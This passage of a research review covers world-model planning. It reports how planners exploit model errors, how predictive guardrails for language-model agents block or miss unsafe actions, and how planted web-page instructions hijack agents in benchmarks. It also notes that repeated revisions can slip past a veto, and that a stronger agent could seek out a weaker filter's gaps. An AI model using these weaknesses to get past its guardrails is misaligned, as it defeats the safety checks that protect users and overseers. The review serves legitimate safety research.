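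The robot arm's planner drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, looked only one action ahead and replanned after every action. In two labs that didn't appear in the training data, the arm reached its target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, it moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials. The planner's objective was only the distance to the goal picture, with no guardrail term, but the researchers capped each movement at about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

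### Plans that get worse with more search

Benchmarks usually let a planner replan and count an episode as a success if it eventually reaches the goal, which can hide bad plans. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and executed the plan from each round without replanning. The clearest decline came with DINO-WM on Wall, the door-steering task. Success fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept improving. After 60 rounds, success was 28%. For 122 of the 148 problems, the plan from at least one round worked, but the plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of those 122.

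The researchers ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages its samples, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost. The TwoRoom task resembles Wall, and PointMaze involves steering a point through a maze. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube; in Reacher, a jointed arm reaches for a target; and in PushT, the system pushes a T-shaped block into place.

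| Task | Planner and world model | Share of solved problems lost by the final plan | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
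| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and the researchers consider those planners sound. Two of the six lost nothing, although with about 50 problems each, a true loss rate of around 6% could have gone unnoticed. Whether a long search does harm therefore depends on which errors a particular model contains and whether the search finds them.

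As with the reservoir's pump schedules, a longer search gives the planner more chances to select a plan that the model overrates. To measure this on Wall, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and real costs. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on the model's errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the search keeps returning to actions that the model's errors make look better than they are.

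Bad plans were hard to identify from the world model's predictions before execution. Given one failed plan and one successful plan, the predicted cost identified the failed one 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where guessing would give 50%. Scores for how unusual the predicted states were reached at most 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. This is expected, because the planner selected every plan for a prediction that ends at the goal. A veto based on the same predictions would therefore have very little information for separating bad plans from good ones.

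Limiting each action to the range in the training data didn't solve the problem either. It reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on Wall, but the share stayed at 16% on Cube because the individual actions were mostly ordinary and the model mispredicted their combination. The limit also lowered the success rate slightly on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

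Tian and colleagues had more success with what they call a round-trip check. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. The check penalizes the plan if its actions differ from that estimate. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. For example, if five actions add up to a move of 10 units but the predicted states look like the start and end of a 4-unit move, the check penalizes the plan for the 6-unit mismatch.

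The table compares this check with stopping the search early, without replanning. The early-stopping figures use the best round for each task, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM, stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM with the check, 30 rounds | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Stopping early, a form of mild optimization, ended the search on Wall before the planner had found good plans for many problems. The check let the search continue with less damage and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. Early stopping also requires engineers to find the right number of rounds by executing plans, which is easy in a simulator but not where a bad plan could hurt someone.

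The check still needs a limit on the search. When the researchers doubled the search to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall, although it rose slightly on Cube. The check brought no significant gain for the six sound planners, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. The check also can't detect a hazard that is missing from an otherwise consistent prediction. In the reservoir example, the predicted water levels could match a schedule of rapid switching perfectly while the real pump burned out.

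The failures on Wall came from an error in DINO-WM's training data. The images show the agent moving two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. A plan to move 20 units might include actions that add up to 20, which would actually move the agent 40. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

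Wall is therefore an unusually bad case, and its numbers probably overstate what happens with clean data. But the model's validation loss, the standard measure of accuracy on records held out of training, looked normal, presumably because those records contained the same mistake. Someone relying on that measure would not have known that long searches of the model were unsafe. The check reached 76% without using any information about the faulty labels.

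### Judging plans instead of generating them

Another kind of planner uses gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the predicted cost. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. They ran the search from 720 saved states and executed the resulting actions. During the first 10 adjustments, the robot's real distance from its subgoal, measured in the model's internal representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, even though the predicted distance had kept falling.

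The next experiment tested whether the same model could at least compare plans. At each of 300 states, the model chose among eight plans, all of which were then executed from the same starting point to find out which was best. Guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time. When all eight plans came from long gradient searches, the model picked the best one 12.0% of the time. It did so 27% of the time with eight recorded action sequences, and 22% of the time with eight suggestions from a network trained to propose plans for a given goal. The model could still tell better plans from worse ones to some extent, but only among plans that had not been optimized against it.

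In CriticJEPA, a network trained on recorded behaviour proposes plans, and the planner uses the world model to choose one. On the standard AntMaze tasks, gradient search succeeded in 67.6% of episodes, and following a single proposal succeeded in 44.7%. Choosing among 100 to 200 proposals at each level of the planner raised success to 78.7%, using about one-eightieth as much computation as gradient search. Success reached 89.1% when the planner also made five small adjustments to each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from it. In a separate test with one world model, two adjustments worked best, at 94.7%, compared with 84.0% for none and 90.7% for 20.

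This arrangement resembles a quantilizer, since picking the best of 100 proposals can make any one plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under the proposer. The adjustments remove that guarantee, because the final plan may not be one of the proposals.

Gradient search is even more vulnerable if it can adjust the imagined intermediate states as well as the actions. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to a state could make the model predict reaching the goal in one step, even from far away. Their planner therefore ignores the gradients that would exploit this and relies mainly on the gradients for the actions. It succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often than existing methods, so in this case removing a way to exploit the model also made the system more useful.

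### Failures caused by the search itself

Many failures in these benchmarks come from the planner rather than the world model. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three world models fixed and changed only how CEM samples actions. The models read actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws each action independently, so the five partly cancel out and the planner rarely tries a sustained movement in one direction. Drawing one action per block and using it for all five steps cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes.

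The standard search was therefore responsible for at least 55% of the failures, or at least 38% at 95% confidence. Errors that no planner could have avoided caused failure in at most 5.1% of episodes. These figures don't contradict the results on Wall, because Yin and colleagues count it as a search failure when a planner exploits an error that another planner would have avoided. They do show that a crude search can miss good plans without gaining any protection from bad ones.

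The same change, repeating actions, made another planner, NG, worse. Its successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. NG executes the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost, while CEM executes an average of its best 30. In a closer look at 24 of those tasks, 35.4% of the movements in NG's plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM. The typical real cost of NG's plans was four times the predicted cost. Averaging seems to dilute extreme candidates, so it may have acted as a mild limit on choice, though nobody added it for safety. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

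*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) studies planners that look H steps ahead but execute only the first K before replanning. These planners usually score a plan only by its predicted state at step H, which the agent never reaches under that plan. For example, a planner that looks 25 steps ahead and executes five could choose a plan that wastes those five but is still predicted to reach the goal on time. It could then make the same choice every time it replans.

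Scoring the predicted state at step K instead fixed the problem on PushT and TwoRoom, and adding up costs along the way fixed much of it on the wider set of tasks. Neither change was enough on a version of TwoRoom where heading straight for the goal is misleading, and the best score based on the model's internal distances succeeded in only 26.5% of cases. Giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. The learned model contained usable information, but the planner's objective used it poorly.

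### Better models and frequent replanning

The corrected labels on Wall are good evidence that a better model can remove most of the effect, but lower average error isn't enough. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that CEM later lost rose from 7% to 10%. That rise is small and could be chance, but if validation loss measured what matters for planning, a fivefold drop should have clearly reduced the share.

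*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains why a model that predicts accurately might still lead to poor plans. Training rewards the model for predicting recorded outcomes, but a planner needs it to correctly rank action sequences that nobody has tried. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) changes the training to address this mismatch. In the examples it presents, the original models often gave good scores to plans with poor results, while the retrained models favoured plans that ended closer to the goal.

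Frequent replanning can make up for a bad plan. On Wall and PointMaze, Yin and colleagues found that the standard planner's first plan failed in 179 of 600 episodes, but only 33 of those still failed after three plans. The standard settings for Wall also stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline that Tian and colleagues measured. With those settings and a second plan, the success rate was 88% without the round-trip check and 89% with it. The harm from a longer search was therefore almost undetectable in ordinary benchmark scores.

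Replanning helped much less in tasks where the system handles objects. On Cube, it raised success from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%. On Push-T, the model DDP-WM failed in 23 of 150 episodes after one plan and still failed in 19 after three.

Replanning can correct a wrong turn, but it can't undo permanent damage such as a burnt-out pump. The navigation benchmarks count a late arrival as a full success, so they don't measure the harm a bad plan does before the agent replaces it. Replanning is therefore weaker protection in dangerous settings than these success rates indicate.

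### Guardrail costs and missing obstacles

Most of these planners had a goal but no guardrail cost, so the experiments test LeCun's safety claim only indirectly. They do suggest that guardrails would have to cover subgoals and combinations of actions, as well as individual actions. On Cube, a cap on individual actions missed the bad combinations. In CriticJEPA's tests on AntMaze, the planner had three levels, with the upper levels choosing subgoals for the lower ones. On tasks with mixed outcomes, the gradient planner placed 2.3% of its top-level subgoals inside walls in failed runs, compared with 0.9% in successful runs. A guardrail applied only to motor commands would miss an impossible or dangerous subgoal. LeCun's 2026 lecture puts guardrails at more than one level.

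*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a simulated driving study by Kwon, Delavari and Nam, also at ICML 2026, comes closest of these experiments to testing a guardrail. They trained a latent world model in the driving simulator CARLA and gave its planner separate cost terms for different parts of the task, including avoiding obstacles. They then trained a small classifier to detect an obstacle from the model's internal state. The classifier scored 0.85 on states based on current camera images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.71 on states the model predicted 15 steps ahead. The model's internal state contained information about the obstacle, but some of it was gradually lost as the model predicted further ahead.

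The planner's measure of uncertainty, based on disagreement among several predictors, didn't reveal the loss. As an obstacle detector it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The car avoided none of the 28 obstacles by default, but it avoided all of them when the researchers gave the planner their coordinates directly from the simulator.

Kwon and colleagues trained only one such model, so another training run might produce one that retains obstacles better. But the result shows a weakness of guardrails that depend on predicted states, because a collision penalty can't affect a plan if the obstacle has disappeared from the predicted future. Replanning with each new camera image restores the obstacle to the model's current state, but this helps only if the predictions continue to include the obstacle for at least as long as the car needs to brake or steer around it.

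## Experiments on language-model agents given predictions of consequences

Language-model agents carry out tasks in steps by calling tools, such as a file search or a payment form. Their world model can be another language model, which describes in words what a proposed action would lead to. Several groups have built guardrails from such predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more prediction helps, whether the predictions are reliable and whether agents use them.

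### Advice and vetoes

Suppose an agent at the water company has to publish a report on water use, and its draft still contains customers' names. Without a world model, the agent publishes the names unless it notices them. If the world model only gives advice, the agent can ask what publishing would lead to, but it can also skip the question or ignore the answer. If the world model can block actions, it assesses each action the guardrail covers. When the predicted risk is too high, the guardrail rejects the action and returns the reasons. The agent then proposes another action, which the world model also assesses.

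Zhao and colleagues compared these three arrangements on two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household chores with hazards, such as pouring water near a power strip. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both the agent and the world model.

All the world models in these experiments are language models trained in ordinary ways, some with extra training on forecasts. None was trained with the method that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. The experiments therefore test how agents use predictions when choosing actions, but they can't show whether the proposed training works.

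### Safety scores, finished tasks and cost

On HarnessAudit, both the safety score (adherence to the limits) and the task-completion score run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
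| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on this benchmark, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. Advice had no consistent effect. Some of these differences are too small to interpret, because Qwen's safety score without prediction ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three comparisons. Advice probably did make Qwen less safe, since its score also fell by 5.9 points when Gemini wrote the forecasts and by 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

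Blocking didn't reliably help with the household chores. The share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It changed by less than two points for the other two agents. GPT's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it could ask for advice, even though it never did. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so it shows how much results can vary without them. Only Gemini's gain is clearly larger than that variation.

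Blocking also used many more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On HarnessAudit, the average task used about 850,000 tokens with blocking, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without prediction. On the chores, blocking roughly tripled token use. Much of the increase comes from sending the history and the rules to the world model again for each check, and from the agent's revisions.

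On HarnessAudit, the agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of runs, and after receiving it, their next action differed from the one they had proposed about nine times out of ten. But only 0% to 20% of the recorded corrections, depending on the agent, turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

### How an accurate world model misses risks

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately, using recordings of finished runs. They gave each of seven world models the beginning of a run and the next action, then asked whether that action would break a rule. They also asked about actions up to five steps later on HarnessAudit and up to two steps later on IS-Bench.

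High accuracy was a poor sign of safety. Zhao and colleagues found that some models with high accuracy in real forecasts caught fewer risks than models with lower accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 actions break a rule, and a world model flags five actions, three of them correctly. It is right about those three and 88 safe actions, so it is 91% accurate, but it misses seven of the ten risks. A world model that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. A world model could also flag the right action but name the wrong rule, which would give the agent poor guidance on what to change.

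Several models caught a much smaller share of the risks after the first step. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, the share was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever rules it received and whether or not it worked through the intermediate steps. The share stayed comparatively steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, which is trained to simulate the environments that agents work in, when it was asked for a direct forecast.

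Part of the decline occurs because predicting violations further ahead is inherently harder. To predict whether the fifth action from now will break a rule, a world model has to predict what the agent will do in between, as well as what the current action will cause. A guardrail that checks every step can judge the fifth action when the agent reaches it, but by then an earlier action may have done something irreversible.

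In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model called Vanguard to forecast the rest of an agent's run and then decide whether the run was safe. When Vanguard could see only the first quarter of each run, attacks on the agent succeeded 28.0% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The rate fell to 17.5% when it could see half of the run and to 7.2% when it could see all of it. The difference was largest on a benchmark of long plans for using a computer, where the rate fell from 49.8% to 7.5%.

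### Reversed forecasts and sandbox tests

Zhao and colleagues then changed what the blocking guardrail told the Qwen agent on HarnessAudit:

| What the guardrail used | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdicts with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With reversed forecasts, the guardrail blocks actions that the world model predicts are safe and allows those it predicts are risky. This gave a higher safety score than the normal forecasts, presumably because most proposed actions were safe, so the guardrail blocked them and left the agent few chances to break rules. Gemini, also given reversed forecasts, scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for task completion. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of how much work the agent finished.

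When Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model's explanations with irrelevant ones, they left its original verdicts in place, so the guardrail still blocked the actions it would normally block. The test is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for their conclusion that safety gains can persist without meaningful content. The result suggests that the veto produced the safety gain, while the explanation helped Qwen find an acceptable alternative, since Qwen's task completion fell by 10.5 points when the explanations were irrelevant. For Gemini, irrelevant explanations lowered both safety and task completion.

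In the sandbox condition, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of forecasting its result, then checked the observed result against the available rules. Qwen's safety score was almost the same as with normal forecasts, and so was GLM's, at 73.8 compared with 74.5. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but every agent still committed some violations.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to a gap between prediction and action, in which later decisions don't reflect what the sandbox showed. Checking one action at a time may also miss some violations. For example, copying customers' names into a private folder may be acceptable until a later step makes the folder public. The sandbox could also have lacked a check for some rules. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it shows that correct forecasts of single steps are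 not enough to prevent all violations, but it doesn't show that the agents ignored the forecasts.

One recorded run shows the problem more directly. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The guardrail let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

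In another run, an agent was about to file a compliance report. The world model found no violations, and the agent cited the risk score of zero as a reason to go ahead. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Here the agent did use the forecast, but it was wrong. Agents can also foresee some hazards without a world model. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

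In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed forecasting errors by giving nine models that process both images and text an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes to their places. These tasks measured success rather than safety, but they test the same combination of world model and decision-maker.

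With the simulator available, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained only one or two points on average, although GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. Use of the simulator ranged from 7% of tasks for the smallest Qwen model to almost all tasks for Llama-4-Maverick, whose success fell the most.

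The agents often got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning. Runs with more simulator calls tended to succeed less often, but this could be because harder tasks led to more calls. In a better test, every agent had to simulate before acting, and average success fell on every task. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents lack a reliable way to decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it. Newer agents may be better at this, since the only two models that gained were among the strongest in the study.

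Correct forecasts are more likely to help when the agent's choice is more structured. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) used 1,590 decisions from a text-based household game, each with four possible actions. A model rated every action, and the agent took the one with the highest rating. When each action came with its true result, three models chose a best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often. The agent didn't have to decide when to ask for a forecast or how long to keep simulating, so it avoided some of the problems that Qian and colleagues observed.

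A forecast helps a single choice when it contains something the model making it doesn't already know. Forecasts that a model wrote for itself changed its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Most of these choices depended on whether an action was possible. For example, an agent can't take a mug from a table it has already left. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. The two larger models spotted more of them, but mostly ones they already rated last. When one of the larger models wrote the forecasts for Llama, Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points.

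Qwen's own forecasts raised its safety score by 8.3 points under blocking, compared with 2.7 for Gemini's and 3.7 for DeepSeek's, although the reasoning above implies that a guardrail using the agent's own model should add little. A likely reason is that an agent can recognise a danger when asked about it and still act dangerously.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in an earlier generation of models. The models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a general description of a dangerous action, and 78% of the time on average when shown a detailed record of an agent's run. When they had to continue the same run themselves, they acted safely only 13% of the time. That figure overstates the usual danger, because the researchers had selected runs in which an agent had already done something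 risky.

Tang and colleagues then had a second copy of the same model review each action and reject risky ones. Before the review, the system rewrote the run as a short general description, because the models were best at judging those. This raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9% to 72%, while only adding safety instructions to its prompt raised the rate to 54%. The reviewer knew no more than the agent, but it had a narrower job and could block actions. A veto can therefore make an agent safer even if the forecast it relies on adds no new information.

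### Why other guardrails report large gains

Zhao and colleagues based their blocking arrangement partly on *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which reported much better results. SafePred's world model forecasts an action's immediate effect and its longer-term effect on the task, then checks both against written policies. If it finds a violation, the agent gets an explanation and revises both its next action and its plan.

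Chen, Liao and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, the guardrail raised compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages to hijack the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%.

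The tests differ in ways that favour SafePred. An instruction planted in a web page is already visible before the agent follows it, so a guardrail can catch it with little prediction. SafePred also has a general rule against actions that depart from the user's task, which covers most hijackings. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that judges actions without forecasting, reached 92.9% compliance on WASP, so most of the improvement in compliance did not require prediction. However, HarmonyGuard's task success was only 76.2%.

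The choice of world model also affected the results. With four other world models, compliance on OS-Harm was between 92% and 94%, but task success was between 19% and 24%, about the same as with no guardrail. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. They also took the policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the guardrail had good information about what counted as harm in the tests. A company writing rules for a new kind of work wouldn't have that advantage. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks, so its errors could affect the results.

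The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm is weak. OS-Harm included 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent complied on 41 of them without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on these tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that figure. The paper's overall and short-term results imply 11 successes, or 25%, compared with 10 without the guardrail.

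Vanguard, the guardrail from *JANUS*, cut the average success rate of attacks across four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. On the one benchmark where Xiong and colleagues also measured performance on ordinary tasks, the agent completed 68% of them with or without the guardrail. On the other three, they reported only attack success, and a guardrail that blocked everything would score perfectly on that measure.

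Xiong and colleagues' training experiments bear on whether designers can develop prediction by itself. They rewarded Vanguard's forecasts both for matching what happened next and for helping the same model reach the right verdict. When they rewarded only accuracy, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to about 14.5%, and the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. When they trained forecasting and judging separately, the attack success rate rose to 25.4%. A forecast can be accurate about most of a run but omit the one event that matters for safety.

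This is less of a problem if the guardrail uses the probability of a specific harm, as Scientist AI's would, because the relevant event is already specified. Vanguard had to select what to include in a summary. Even when Xiong and colleagues supplied a summary of the true future, some verdicts were wrong and 5.2% of attacks succeeded.

### More candidates and stronger agents

These guardrails mostly judged one proposed action at a time. If an agent instead generates many actions and takes the one with the best forecast, it can exploit errors in a language model, as the planners in the robot simulations exploited errors in their models. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time.

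A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when given everyone's orders, and 21% of the time when given just the agent's own. Ni and colleagues then let an agent choose among up to ten sets of orders, using a smaller fine-tuned model to predict the result of each. When this model was given the other players' orders, offering more choices improved the real results. Without those orders, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain hardly changed. The agent increasingly chose orders that the model overrated. The opponents followed a fixed program, so the forecasts could be less accurate against human players who adapt.

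A guardrail that lets an agent revise a blocked action creates a small version of this problem, because each revision is another chance to find an action that the world model wrongly predicts is safe. In the kettle run, the agent's second proposal to pour passed while the power strip was still live, even though the agent wasn't trying to deceive the guardrail. Limiting revisions would reduce the risk, but the agent would abandon more tasks.

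A much stronger agent, or a person using one, could deliberately look for such gaps. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some AI systems, a filter much weaker than the system cannot catch every harmful request. Bengio and colleagues already require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the extra computation for checking is hard to avoid.

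SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens per task as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long. *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a guardrail that needs less computation. It replaces the forecasting language model with a small recurrent network that updates its estimate of risk as the agent works. A company would have less reason to switch off such a guardrail, but the guardrail could be far less capable than the agent it checks.

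## Whether trained networks keep prediction and choice apart

In the guardrail experiments, engineers separated prediction from choice by using one call to a language model to forecast what an action would do and another to choose the action. Training does not impose this separation inside a single network. A network that learns to act may also learn a world model, and a network that learns to predict may end up with something that works like a planner. A theorem settles part of the question of whether learning to act produces a world model. Researchers have had to investigate the rest by examining the insides of trained networks.

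### Competent agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned how its environment responds to actions if it can achieve a wide enough range of long goals. The proof applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the pump house and then starting the pump, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't act at random, and for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

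Let P be the probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The procedure works like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky pump starts 70% of the time when someone presses its switch, and an outsider wants to learn this from the agent's behaviour. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then get at most r starts in 20 tries, or press a red button and then get more than r starts in 20 tries. The agent can't change the pump's odds, so it does best by picking the likelier option. The outsider repeats this with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfect agent presses red up to r = 13, since more than 13 starts has a 61% chance. At r = 14 it switches to green, since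 at most 14 starts has a 58% chance. The outsider then divides 14 by 20 to estimate the pump's chance of starting, which gives 0.7.

For this pump and a δ of 10%, the bound is about 7 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.7 points at depth 10,001. With a δ of 90%, it is about 20 points and 2 points at the same depths. So even an agent that performs far below the best possible level must have an accurate model if it keeps up that performance on very long goals.

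Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the environment, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons always gets at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about the world. Cifuentes points out that the result for partial observability relies on goals that refer to the true states of the world,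 including ones the agent can't see. If the goals referred only to its observations, the agent could do perfectly without knowing the underlying world. For example, an agent told to keep a gauge reading at 39 metres must understand the gauge but may not need to understand the water it measures.

### What follows for a limited decision-maker

The theorem implies that an agent can't be kept ignorant of its environment and still be good at many long tasks. It also means that knowledge of the environment won't stay in the component labelled "world model". In LeCun's design, for example, a fast policy network learns to copy the planner. If that network became competent at a wide range of long goals, its choices would have to encode the environment's dynamics too.

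Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It can therefore perform well without a world model, though this doesn't make it safe.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that engineers could use the procedure to extract a world model from a capable agent and check the agent's plans against it. This might supply the model that guaranteed safe AI needs. But the extracted model could miss rare disasters. If a pump setting has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a burnout, the bound at depth 101 with a δ of 10% allows an error of about 15 in 10,000, so the model's estimate of the risk could be zero. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent isn't required to learn very unlikely transitions.

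The theorem doesn't show that a world model must contain an agent. A table of every transition probability is a perfect world model, but it contains no goal and no rule for choosing actions. Someone would have to add both to get an agent. So the theorem is no evidence against the first condition, that learning to predict creates no goals. It also concerns only the information in an agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it chooses, let alone that it plans.

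### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate tree search explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network picks each move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

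"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network didn't. The best line in each puzzle runs for at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next. Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so the researchers could overwrite one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, doing this to the square where the third move lands cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal numbers, identified the best third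 move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network works out later moves and uses them to choose the first. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary positions, because the researchers picked puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along more than one line of play, but the amount varied greatly with the position.

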